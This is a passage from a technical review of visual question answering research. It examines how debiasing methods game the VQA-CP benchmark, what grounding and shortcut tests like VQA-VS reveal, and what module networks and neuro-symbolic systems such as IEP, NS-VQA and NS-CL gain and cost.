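|---|---|---|---|---|---|
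| Ordinary | UpDn | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% |
| Adversarial | UpDn | 41.17% | 65.49% | 15.48% | 35.48% |
| Learned-Mixin | UpDn | 48.78% | 72.78% | 14.61% | 45.58% |
| Learned-Mixin +H | UpDn | 52.01% | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% |
| Ordinary | RUBi baseline | 38.46% | 42.85% | 12.81% | 43.20% |
| RUBi | RUBi baseline | 47.11% | 68.65% | 20.28% | 43.18% |
| CF-VQA, additive | RUBi baseline | 55.05% | 90.61% | 21.50% | 45.61% |

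Every method gained at least 23 points on yes/no questions, while none gained more than 2.5 on "other" questions. If the networks had become much better at using the image, they would probably have improved more at naming colours, sports and objects. Yes/no questions have only two likely answers, so a network that has learned to avoid the usual one will give the other, whatever the image shows.

### Random guesses can beat the trained methods

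*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows how well a method can score on VQA-CP by avoiding the usual answers. VQA-CP puts each group of questions entirely into either the training set or the test set, so an answer that is common in training for some question type tends to be rare or absent in the test. The paper uses a guesser that counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, then picks answers at random with probabilities inversely proportional to those counts. It leaves out very rare answers, which would otherwise dominate. If "no" was four times as common as "yes" for some question type, the guesser picks "yes" four times as often as "no".

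The guesser uses only the first few words of the question and no image. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, more than any method published at the time. On the remaining questions it scored 0.02%, because there are too many possible answers to guess the right one by chance. On questions held out from the training set, where answers were as frequent as in training, it scored only 55.36% on yes/no questions and 11.12% on number questions.

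The paper reports a similar pattern for a trained network that gave its second-ranked answer instead of its top-ranked one. Yes/no accuracy rose from 42.98% to 82.44% on the VQA-CP test and fell from 79.45% to 44.12% on the held-out questions.

Another experiment used a penalty that looks quite reasonable. During training, the network also saw each question with a random image, and the penalty discouraged it from giving the right answer in that case:

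loss = Σ L(f(q, v), a) + λ · Σ P(a | q, ṽ)

where L is the ordinary loss, v is the right image, ṽ is a random one and a is the right answer for v. The idea is that a network shouldn't be confident about a picture it hasn't seen, much as one might train a model to decline when there is no image at all. But this penalty doesn't teach the network to be unsure. On a yes/no question, making "no" less likely makes "yes" more likely. Since the right answer in training is usually the common one, the network learns to favour the rare one.

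| Weight of the penalty | VQA-CP v2 test | Held-out training questions | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.82% | 64.73% | 59.93% |
| λ = 5 | 51.15% | 59.28% | 59.22% |
| λ = 12 | 55.37% | 54.24% | 57.24% |

With the larger weight, the network gained over 16 points on the VQA-CP test but lost more than 10 in-distribution. The results on the VQA-CP test and VQA v2 alone would show a large gain and only a small loss.

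These results illustrate three practices the paper criticises in VQA-CP research, including relying on knowledge of how the dataset was made. For instance, Learned-Mixin's helper uses the same question types that define the groups. More generally, any method that weakens the link between question and answer can benefit from the reversal, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

Another problem is choosing settings on the test set. VQA-CP has no validation set with answer frequencies that differ from the training set's, so researchers used test scores to choose a penalty's weight or when to stop training. Those settings can then be tuned to the way the test set reverses the training frequencies, which nobody would know in advance on a real out-of-distribution problem.

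The remaining practice is to measure in-distribution accuracy by retraining on VQA v2, which means the accuracy comes from a different network. Because the answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, this network learns no strong preference for particular answers, so a method that reverses such preferences does little harm to its accuracy.

The paper compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. It still considers VQA-CP useful, with some changes to how it is used. It recommends holding out 8,000 of the training questions and testing the same trained model on both these and the official test set. It also suggests that researchers focus on the "other" questions, where random guessing barely helps, and possibly train only on those. Finally, it recommends tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method and averaging results over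 several training runs when improvements are small.

### Maps of where people look helped no more than random ones

Some methods for VQA-CP try to improve grounding directly. HINT and SCR fine-tune a trained UpDn network with human judgments about which image regions matter for a question. Both measure how sensitive an answer's probability is to small changes in each region's features. HINT penalises the network if its ranking of the regions by sensitivity differs from the human ranking. SCR penalises it if the right answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the right one to the region that matters most.

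Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked whether the gains depended on the human judgments by replacing them with bad ones:

| Regions that training favoured | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions that people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The opposite regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
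| Random regions, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The small differences between the good and bad versions were not statistically significant. Any two versions of the same method were also both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions.

Shrestha and colleagues noticed that all the versions did worse on the training questions, where accuracy fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They suspected that interfering with training was enough to make the network forget some of the usual answers. To test this, they added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, including the right one:

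loss = BCE(P, right answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the predicted scores P are from their targets. This penalty contains no information about images. Applying it to just 1% of the training questions raised the test score to 48.9%.

Most of this comes from the yes/no questions. In VQA-CP v2, "no" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" is more common in the test set, so a weaker preference for "no" helps. The penalty raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 69.8%, but accuracy on "other" questions rose only from 47.2% to 47.8%.

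The human maps had some effect on which image regions influenced the network's answers. With the correct maps, the correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human judgments rose from 0.011 to 0.102, more than with random maps, but remained low. Even when the answer was correct, the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant ones only 29.76% of the time for HINT and 19.78% for SCR.

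These methods may never have been tested fairly. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that training and testing for grounding assume that the relevant information is present in the network's visual input. Often it isn't, because the image features are imperfect. A network can't learn to rely on a banana if its features represent the banana as something else. They found that grounding methods can be much more effective when the evaluation corrects for this. Their result is compatible with the finding by Shrestha and colleagues that better grounding did not cause the gains on VQA-CP, which leaves open whether better grounding can help.

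### Shortcuts that don't depend on the question type

VQA-CP changes only the link between question types and answers. A model could do well on it and still use other shortcuts, such as the link between rackets and the answer "tennis". *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced VQA-VS (for "varying shortcuts") to test whether models rely on any of nine shortcuts.

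Four of the shortcuts are in the question: its type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, and the type together with a keyword. Two are in the image: a key object or a pair of them. The other three combine words with objects. To find the keyword of a question, the researchers looked for the word most strongly associated with its answer, using

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) · f(a) / K) ]

Here f(w) and f(a) are the numbers of examples that contain the word w and the answer a, f(w, a) is the number that contain both, and K is the total number of examples. The denominator is how many examples would contain both if the word and the answer were unrelated. They selected key objects in a similar way.

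The training set is a random 70% of the pooled VQA v2 questions, so it keeps their natural answer frequencies. Another random 25% forms an in-distribution test. For each shortcut, the researchers sorted this test set into groups, such as all questions with the keyword "banana". In groups where some answers were much more common than others, they kept only the questions with rare answers. A model that gives the usual answer fails on these questions, even though the training set was not rearranged to reverse the test's answer frequencies. The researchers selected models on in-distribution validation questions, so no information about the harder tests leaked into training.

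| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS, question-type test | VQA-VS, mean of nine tests | VQA-VS, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi baseline | 37.23% | 27.33% | 42.65% | 62.03% |
| With RUBi | 48.08% | 21.79% | 38.73% | 59.09% |
| UpDn | 41.57% | 32.43% | 46.80% | 65.20% |
| With Learned-Mixin +H | 52.01% | 33.36% | 45.85% | 56.89% |
| LXMERT | 47.19% | 36.46% | 53.70% | 72.21% |

RUBi and Learned-Mixin +H each added more than 10 points on VQA-CP but lowered the average on VQA-VS. RUBi did worse than its baseline even on the question-type test, which targets the shortcut it was designed to counter. Learned-Mixin +H gained about one point on that test but lost more than eight points in-distribution.

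Si and colleagues also tested SSL, a method that creates extra training examples to balance the data. SSL raised UpDn's average on the nine tests by 0.24 points when they selected the model by its score on those tests, but lowered it by 1.18 points when they selected the model by its score on in-distribution questions.

LXMERT, which learned from a large collection of images and text before training on VQA, did best on all nine tests. Si and colleagues conclude that better joint representations of images and language help against many shortcuts. LXMERT answered more of the hard questions correctly, but it improved about as much on the easier ones. The gap between its in-distribution score and its average on the nine tests was 18.5 points, compared with 18.4 for UpDn. By that measure, it relied on the usual answers about as much as UpDn did. The gap can also be misleadingly small. Learned-Mixin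 +H had a gap of only 11 points, but mainly because its in-distribution score had fallen.

VQA-VS has its own weaknesses. The nine shortcuts overlap, so a result on one test can partly reflect another. The key objects come from a list of only 81 categories, and automatic keyword selection makes mistakes that a person would not.

### Which gains survive

A convincing gain would appear on the "other" questions of VQA-CP and leave the same model's in-distribution accuracy intact. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* lists results for networks trained and tested on those questions alone:

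| Method | VQA-CP v2 test, before and after | Held-out training questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Unshuffling | 43.33% → 48.06% | 54.74% → 53.98% |
| Gradient supervision | 43.33% → 44.70% | 54.74% → 56.10% |
| Random-image penalty, λ = 4 | 45.96% → 47.95% | 59.14% → 56.89% |

Unshuffling divides the training data into subsets and looks for patterns that hold in all of them. It gained 4.7 points, the most in the table, and lost less than one. But it works best on VQA-CP if the subsets follow the question types, which again uses knowledge of how the dataset was built. Gradient supervision, which learns from altered versions of training examples, gained less but improved on both sets of questions. Even the random-image penalty, at a moderate weight, brought a real improvement of about two points with a similar loss, though this is far less than the 16 points it seemed to gain on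 the full test.

A gain on yes/no questions can also be real if the method removes the preference for the usual answer without reversing it. Such a network should do about equally well on the test and on held-out questions from the training distribution. In Niu and colleagues' supplementary results, the additive version of CF-VQA scored 90.61% on the test's yes/no questions but only 66.24% on in-distribution ones, which suggests that it had come to favour the rare answer.

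Another version of CF-VQA, which multiplies the three scores, looks much better. On UpDn it scored 74.81% on the test and 79.09% in-distribution. An ordinary network of the same type scored 42.98% and 79.45% in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, so CF-VQA seems to have gained over 30 points on the test while losing less than half a point in-distribution. Both its scores are close to the 81% that UpDn reaches on yes/no questions after training on the more balanced VQA v2. This is the strongest result among the methods that use a question-only helper, though the ordinary network's scores come from a different paper, which may have held out different questions. Si and colleagues did not include CF-VQA in their experiments, so it is not known whether it would also improve results on the nine tests of VQA-VS.

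## Do neural module networks keep perception and reasoning apart?

### A new network for each question

The methods in the previous section used the same network for every question. A neural module network is assembled for each question from small reusable networks, called modules. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) proposed this design because questions overlap. "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding the dog, so they can share a dog-finding module.

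Most modules pass each other attention maps. An attention map is a grid of numbers laid over the image, with high values in the places that matter. The original design had five types of module:

| Module | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | Image | Map | attend[dog] highlights dogs |
| re-attend | Map | Map | re-attend[above] shifts the highlighted area upwards |
| combine | Two maps | Map | combine[and] keeps the overlap |
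| classify | Image and map | Answer | classify[color] names the colour of the highlighted area |
| measure | Map | Answer | measure[is] checks whether anything is highlighted |

A standard grammatical parser analyses the question, and fixed rules turn its analysis into a layout, which specifies the modules and how they connect. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the network works as follows:

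1. One attend module highlights the red shapes and another highlights the circles.
2. re-attend[above] moves the second map's highlights upwards, so that they cover the area above each circle.
3. combine[and] keeps only the places highlighted in both maps.
4. measure[is] finds that something is still highlighted, and the network answers "yes".

In theory, this separates perception from reasoning. The attend modules extract information from the image, and the layout determines how to combine it. But the modules' names are only labels. Andreas and colleagues stress that nothing makes the module for cats a cat detector at the start of training. The modules learn together, and the only feedback is whether the final answer is right. The hope is that a module used in many different questions will learn the one job that helps with all of them.

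This seemed to work on SHAPES, a set of 244 yes/no questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes. The module network scored 90.6%, compared with 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. It still scored 89.7% on the longest questions, which need six modules, after training only on shorter ones.

### The direct path from question to answer

Photographs were harder. On VQA v1, the modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Andreas and colleagues therefore added a question-only network, which computes a probability for each answer from the whole question. The system takes a weighted geometric average of this network's predictions and the modules' predictions. The combined system scored 54.8%.

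One reason for the addition was grammar. The parser reduces "what is flying" and "what are flying" to the same expression, although the answers should be "kite" and "kites" respectively. Another reason was to supply a language prior, since "brown" is a reasonable guess for the colour of a bear when the image is poor.

The question-only network lets the wording of a question affect the answer without going through anything computed from the image. A system with such a network can answer correctly even when its modules fail. Its modules also have less to learn from questions that the question-only network already answers well.

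This may explain why the module network scored only about half as well on VQA-CP v2 as on VQA v2. Agrawal and colleagues conjectured that the extra question encoder caused the drop. The network's yes/no score is consistent with this, falling from 73.38% to 38.94%, which is below chance, as were the other networks' scores. The modules may still have helped a little, since the network scored 2.5 points higher than the attention network SAN on VQA-CP v2 despite scoring slightly lower on VQA v2.

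Removing the encoder might not be enough. The classify[color] module trains only on questions about colour, so it could learn by itself that "white" is a common answer.

### CLEVR controls the questions and supplies the programs

Testing whether modules can reason requires questions that take several steps to answer and are hard to guess. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) generated both the images and the questions in *CLEVR* by computer. The dataset has 100,000 rendered scenes and about 850,000 questions. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (2022) lists the possible objects as cubes, cylinders and spheres in two sizes, two materials and eight colours.

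Each question starts as a program, which a template then turns into English. The program for "How many large things are either cyan metallic cylinders or yellow blocks?" selects the cyan metal cylinders and the yellow cubes, merges the two sets, keeps the large objects and counts them. The program comes with the question, so researchers can check a system's steps as well as its answer.

CLEVR limits several shortcuts. A cube has no usual colour, so general knowledge helps little. The generator discards questions to make the answers roughly equally common within each of 90 question families. It also rejects questions that a system could answer without following every step. For example, it rejects "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere is then irrelevant.

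The blind scores are still fairly high, mostly because many questions have only two possible answers. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) reports 42.1% for giving the most common answer to each question type and 47.0% for a question-only network. The question-only network scored 12.2% when asked to name one of the eight colours, which is about chance, but 73.2% on questions about whether one group of objects was smaller than another. It can probably guess some of these answers from the wording, since a scene is likely to contain fewer small red metal cubes than spheres.

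### Learning the layout

The standard parser failed on CLEVR's long questions. In 2017, two systems replaced it with a network that learns to write the layout.

Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, introduced End-to-End Module Networks, or N2NMN. A recurrent network reads the question and outputs one module at a time. For each module m, it also weights the words of the question:

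x_m = Σᵢ αᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the i-th word and αᵢ is its weight. A single find module looks for whatever the highly weighted words describe, so the system doesn't need a separate module for each kind of object. The count module receives only an attention map, not the words or the image.

Choosing a layout is a discrete step, so ordinary gradients cannot train it. Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which tries out layouts and makes the successful ones more likely. They compared this with first imitating "expert" layouts, which they derived from CLEVR's programs by hand-written rules:

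| System | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original modules with expert layouts | 72.1% |
| N2NMN, layouts learned from scratch | 69.0% |
| N2NMN, imitating expert layouts | 78.9% |
| N2NMN, imitation and then reinforcement learning | 83.7% |

When N2NMN learned from scratch, it scored between 48.6% and 53.9% on questions about whether two objects shared an attribute, which is no better than guessing. After imitation and reinforcement learning, it scored at least 82.8% on each kind of comparison. On the photographs in VQA v1, the full method scored 64.9%, almost the same as MCB, which has no modules and scored 64.7%.

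Hu and colleagues also noticed that a find module meant only to locate a red metal object gave weight to the word "right". They suggest that it was restricting its search to the left half of the image, because the next module would search to the right of whatever it found. If so, a perception module was doing part of the spatial reasoning.

The other system, known as IEP, divides the work between two networks:

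z = π(q) and a = φ(v, z)

In IEP, the program generator π turns the question q into a program z without access to the image v. The execution engine φ assembles modules to match the program and runs them on the image, but never receives the question. The question can therefore affect the answer only through the program, including any information the program carries about the likely answer. All of IEP's modules have nearly the same internal design, and they pass each other 128 numbers for each position in the image, whereas an attention map has only one.

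IEP scored 96.9% on CLEVR when it trained on all 700,000 programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 88.6% with 9,000. People scored 92.6%. Johnson and colleagues highlighted the parts of the image that affected the answer and found that replacing "left" with "right" in a program moved the highlights accordingly. They concluded from examples alone that the modules performed their intended functions.

The programs themselves were less reliable. Yi and colleagues found that after training on 9,000 example programs, IEP recovered only about half of the true programs and tended to produce long, wrong ones that still led to the right answer. That figure may be too low, because an exact comparison counts some equivalent programs as wrong. But the training method makes wrong programs likely. After learning from the examples, the generator is rewarded only for right answers, and a wrong program for a yes/no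 question will give the right answer about half the time by luck. Training on more examples largely fixed this. Johnson and colleagues found that with about 20,000, IEP recovered nearly all the programs.

IEP also had trouble with new combinations of shape and colour. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7% on a version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Even with a correct program, IEP can mistake colour for shape because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, a model that never sees a red cube has no reason to learn that "red" refers to a colour and not a shape.

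### SQOOP: the right layout matters more than having modules

If modules have separate jobs, they should also work in combinations that never occurred in training. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a very simple dataset called SQOOP. Each image shows five letters or digits in random positions. Each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

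In the hardest version, each character that comes first in a question is paired with only one other character in training. For example, when "A" comes first, the second character might always be "7". The training set has a million examples but only 144 different questions, and the test uses the other 4,896. Both characters are always in the image, so a model can't answer just by checking that they are present.

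The researchers connected three identically designed modules in different ways. In the tree layout, two modules each receive the image and one character's name, and the third receives their outputs and the relation. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next. After training on a few pairs, the tree answered almost every question correctly, while the chain did barely better than chance. The chain did well when the training set included every pair, so it could learn the task but not generalise from a few examples of it.

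Networks without a question-specific layout came in between. MAC, which performs a series of attention steps, got 13.67% of the answers wrong on average. FiLM, which uses the question to adjust the layers of an image network, got 34.73% wrong. MAC's results varied widely. In the 3 of 15 runs where it made almost no errors, it had learned to use separate steps for the two characters, much like the tree.

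The tree had the advantage of a layout designed for the task. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) makes this point about its own SQOOP results, which also favoured module networks. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore let the network choose between tree and chain during training. These are the error rates on the hardest version:

| Initial probability of choosing the tree | IEP-style modules | N2NMN-style modules |
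|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.89% | 47.54% |
| 0.5 | 1.64% | 0.78% |
| 0.9 | 0.16% | 0.41% |

When the tree layout started with a low probability, the network usually failed to find it. Even 0.1 is higher than one could expect in a realistic task, which has far more than two possible layouts.

When the tree was fixed but the modules had to learn which words to use, the average error was still 27.19%. If "A" always appears with "7", a module that mixes up the two words is not penalized in training. When each character appeared with two others instead of one, nine out of ten runs succeeded. The failure therefore came from a regularity in the questions, though not one that predicted the answer.

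### CLOSURE: modules can fail even with the right program

SQOOP has one kind of question. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tests new combinations of phrases from CLEVR. CLEVR contains phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube" and questions that compare two objects, but it never uses such a phrase inside a comparison. CLOSURE's seven tests put these "same as" phrases into new contexts, including comparisons and questions with "and" or "or", while keeping the same kind of images.

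The researchers tested IEP's modules and a new type, Vector-NMN, with programs from a learned generator and with the true programs. The last column averages all seven tests:

| Modules | Programs | Comparison | "Or" | "And" | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEP | Generated | 89.2% | 34.1% | 37.6% | 64.5% |
| IEP | True | 90.7% | 44.8% | 64.9% | 73.8% |
| Vector-NMN | Generated | 95.3% | 64.9% | 32.5% | 75.6% |
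| Vector-NMN | True | 98.5% | 91.5% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| MAC (no modules) | None | 65.3% | 75.2% | 63.7% | 73.8% |

Even with the true programs, IEP's modules did no better on average than MAC. This is a serious problem for a design meant to let modules be recombined freely.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that IEP's modules passed on too much information. A module that outputs 128 numbers per position can pass on far more than the result of its own step. The next module can come to depend on the extra information, and then fail when the modules are combined in a new way. Each Vector-NMN module also receives the image, but passes on only a single list of numbers for the whole scene. Further experiments suggested that this compression was the main reason Vector-NMN did better. It is still unclear why IEP-style modules generalised perfectly on SQOOP with the tree layout.

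The gap between generated and true programs shows that the generator was the other weak point. The researchers then added 36 training examples for each test. Vector-NMN's score on the "and" test rose to 87.8% when these examples included programs, but reached only 40.8% when they included answers alone, because the right program was so improbable that the generator never produced it.

### Modules often don't do the job they are named for

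Accuracy on new questions is only indirect evidence of what each module does. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked the modules' outputs directly in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. They used NLVR2, in which a system must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true.

For "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs, filters out those that are not black, and checks that the two counts are equal. Each find or filter module gives every candidate box in the photographs a probability of belonging to its output. The researchers marked the correct boxes for 536 examples and scored the modules with

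F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of selected boxes that are correct and R is the share of correct boxes that the module selected. They averaged this score over the examples. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the object detector did not propose a suitable box for everything. All the networks received the true programs, so a bad layout could not be to blame.

| Counting module | Additional measures | Accuracy | F₁ |
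|---|---|---|---|
| Uses image features | None | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adds up the boxes' probabilities | None | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Allows for overlapping boxes | None | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Allows for overlapping boxes | Hides other words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Allows for overlapping boxes | Pretrains find and filter | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Allows for overlapping boxes | Both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate module network had the least faithful modules. Its counting module had access to the image features, so it could perform the earlier modules' tasks itself. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though the find module had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes. Removing the counting module's access to the image features made the other modules more faithful.

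Information also leaked through the word encodings. The network encodes each word together with its context, so the encoding of "car" in "red car" may already contain "red". The find module can then select only red cars, which leaves the filter module with nothing to do. Encoding each word without its context reduced this problem. Pretraining the find and filter modules on objects with labelled boxes also helped, and the two measures together raised F₁ to 0.47, which was still only about halfway to the upper limit.

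An unfaithful module may still use the image. The counting module that also performed the other modules' steps may have used the photographs quite well. But the program no longer explains how the network reached its answer, and researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer which step failed.

More faithful modules did not reliably generalise better either. In three tests with longer or newly combined programs on NLVR2, the least faithful network tended to do best. But on DROP, which asks questions about written passages, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when networks trained on "maximum" and "greater than" questions were tested on "minimum" and "less than" questions.

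### What the separation depends on

A module network can keep perception and reasoning apart only if the question has no direct path to the answer, the layout is correct, and each module is held to its own task, for example by direct supervision or by limits on its inputs and outputs. Removing the direct path was not enough for IEP, and ground-truth programs were not enough on CLOSURE or NLVR2. None of these experiments combined all the conditions on VQA-CP, so it is unknown how much they would reduce reliance on the usual answers.

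These conditions are also hard to meet outside CLEVR. CLEVR includes programs because a computer wrote its questions, but people's questions about photographs come without programs or labelled boxes for each step. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) identifies this need for supervision as a main limit on module networks. It describes newer systems, such as ViperGPT and VisProg, in which a language model writes the program and ready-made vision models carry out the visual steps. These systems don't have to learn the layout and the modules together from answers alone, which was the source of many of the failures above.

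## What does a symbolic reasoner gain, and what does it cost?

Module networks often failed because their reasoning modules were neural networks, which learned to do more than their own step. Yi and colleagues' NS-VQA avoided this by using ordinary code for the reasoning. For example, a counting function written in Python returns the length of a list, and training cannot change what it does.

### One question, step by step

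To build its table of objects, NS-VQA uses one network to outline and classify them and another to estimate their positions. The system discards detections that score below 0.9. Here are four of the six objects from one of Yi and colleagues' examples, without their positions:

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Sphere | Rubber | Grey |
| 2 | Small | Cube | Metal | Grey |
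| 3 | Large | Cylinder | Rubber | Grey |
| 4 | Large | Sphere | Metal | Red |

The question is about a grey ball of the same size as the cylinder, and asks what the ball is made of. A recurrent network that receives only the question translates it into a program, and the code runs the program on the table:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| scene | Objects 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| filter_shape[cylinder] | A list containing only object 3 |
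| unique | Object 3 itself |
| same_size | Objects 1 and 4, the others of that size |
| filter_color[gray] | A list containing only object 1 |
| filter_shape[sphere] | The same list |
| unique | Object 1 itself |
| query_material | "Rubber" |

The code takes the answer from the first row of the table, regardless of how often "rubber" was the right answer in training. Without an image, the table would be empty. The code would then answer "0" to counting questions and "no" when asked whether something exists, and it would have nothing to look up for the question about the ball. When the output of one operation does not fit the next, NS-VQA picks at random from the answers the last operation could give, here "rubber" or "metal".

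### A few hundred programs are enough

The scene parser, which produces the table, trained on 4,000 computer-generated images labelled with the outline and attributes of every object. The question parser, which writes the program, first trained on 270 questions with their correct programs, three from each of CLEVR's 90 question families. It then trained on CLEVR's other training questions with their answers but not their programs.

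For this second stage, Yi and colleagues used REINFORCE, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The parser writes a program z for a question q, the code runs it, and the reward r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The parser's parameters then change in proportion to

(r − b) · ∇ log π(z | q)

where π(z | q) is the probability that the parser gives to that program and b is a running average of past rewards. Programs that earn more than the average become more likely.

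This works badly if the parser starts with too few correct programs. Suppose only 30% of its programs earn a reward, so b is 0.3. A wrong program for a yes/no question still gives the right answer about half the time, so its r − b averages 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and training makes it more likely. If 90% of programs earned a reward, the same program would average 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and become less likely.

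The results depended heavily on the number of annotated programs:

| Annotated programs | Counting | Comparing numbers | Naming an attribute | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 64.5% | 53.7% | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| 180 | 85.0% | 83.4% | 92.2% | 89.5% |
| 270 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

NS-VQA did little better than chance on yes/no questions comparing numbers when it had 90 programs. It made almost no mistakes with 270, and did better than the module network IEP had with 700,000. Each of NS-VQA's tables also takes up less than 100 bytes, compared with at least 20,000 for the image or image features that IEP has to store.

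The model did not always need a correct program to reach the right answer. With 500 annotations, 88% of the programs matched the true ones. Answers were already almost perfect with 270 annotations, so most of the other 12% must have led to the right answer too. Some of the differences were harmless. In one example, the program found the correct objects, then kept only those that were also in the list of all objects, which changes nothing.

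### Shortcuts can still enter through the parsers

The question parser can still learn that "yes" is a common answer. In NS-VQA's language, the two-step program "scene, exist" checks whether the image contains any object, so its answer is always "yes". A parser trained by reward alone on VQA v1's "Is there a clock" questions could output "scene, exist" for all of them and be rewarded on the 98% whose answer is "yes". The risk is much lower on CLEVR because its answers are more balanced and the annotated programs give the parser a better starting point.

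The scene parser can learn shortcuts too. Yi and colleagues found that when cubes and cylinders swapped colours, NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, even lower than IEP's, because the scene parser had learned to tell the two shapes apart by colour.

Because the parts are separate, the researchers could show that only the scene parser caused the errors. With a scene parser trained on ordinary CLEVR images, the same question parser and code scored 99.7%. They could also repair the scene parser alone. A network that recognised shapes from greyscale images brought the score to 98.4% without any examples of the new colour combinations. Further training on labelled images of both old and new combinations also worked, and needed no new questions or programs. But when the scene parser was trained further on only the new combinations, accuracy on the old ones dropped to 64.9%, apparently because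 it had just learned the opposite association.

To use the greyscale repair, someone has to know that colour is irrelevant to shape and notice that the system is using it as a shortcut. The system's designers will not always know what its perception relies on.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that reasoning transfers more easily than perception. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Take A Step Back*, trained networks on five sets of visual puzzles. On SVRT, a set about relations between simple shapes, networks with a shared reasoning part and a separate image encoder for each task scored 86.64%, about the same as fully separate networks. Networks with a shared encoder and separate reasoning parts scored 58.24%. Sharing the reasoning part worked better than sharing the encoder on all five sets, even though the reasoning part was an ordinary neural network and not symbolic code.

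### The table and the operations limit what can be asked

NS-VQA's table has columns for CLEVR's three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and its program language has a separate filter operation for each value. No program exists for "Is the cube cracked?" because the table does not record cracks and no operation tests for them.

Moving NS-VQA to a new kind of image means redesigning both its scene table and its operations. For scenes from the game Minecraft, Yi and colleagues replaced the table's columns with each object's type, position and the direction it faces. They also added operations such as finding the closest creature. NS-VQA scored 87.3% with 500 annotated programs. Most of its mistakes came from objects that were largely hidden behind others.

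The code has no access to the image, so it can't correct mistakes in the table. If the scene parser records the grey ball as metal, the code outputs "metal". If the parser records the cylinder as small, the search for a grey ball of the same size finds nothing.

On questions that people wrote about CLEVR images, NS-VQA scored 67.8% with 500 annotated programs, and IEP scored 49.2%. With 18,000 programs, the scores were 67.0% and 66.6%, so the symbolic system's advantage almost disappeared. NS-VQA is nearly perfect on the same kind of images, so most of its errors must have come from the questions. Either the parser misunderstood people's wording or the questions needed something that the table and operations could not express.

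Using a symbolic reasoner on photographs requires extra labelling. CLEVR's generator records where every object is, but for photographs people have to supply this information or a network has to estimate it. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar, Yu and Idris, 2025) reports that symbolic methods need such annotations, including object outlines and attributes, and that these are often hard to extract from pixels.

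### NS-CL learns its concepts from questions and answers

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, tried to do without annotated programs and attribute labels. Their system, NS-CL, describes each object by a list of numbers instead of a row of labels. To decide whether an object o is a cube, it compares the object's shape with a learned vector for "cube":

P(o is a cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

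ShapeOf is a small network that extracts information about shape, v_cube is the vector for "cube", and cos measures how similar the network's output is to that vector. The constants γ and τ shift and scale the result, and σ turns it into a probability.

A filter operation in NS-CL gives every object a probability of belonging to the result, whereas NS-VQA's filters either keep an object or drop it. These probabilities make it possible to calculate how a small change in the vector for "cube" would affect the answer, so training can adjust the visual concepts directly with only the correct answers as supervision. The question parser still learns by REINFORCE.

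Learning concepts and programs together is difficult because each depends on the other. Mao and colleagues therefore started with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" A wrong program is less likely to give the right answer to a short question. They then added questions about relations, followed by more complex questions.

NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR after training on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the usual number, with no annotated programs. The attention network MAC also scored 98.9% when trained on all the images, but only 67.3% when trained on a tenth of them.

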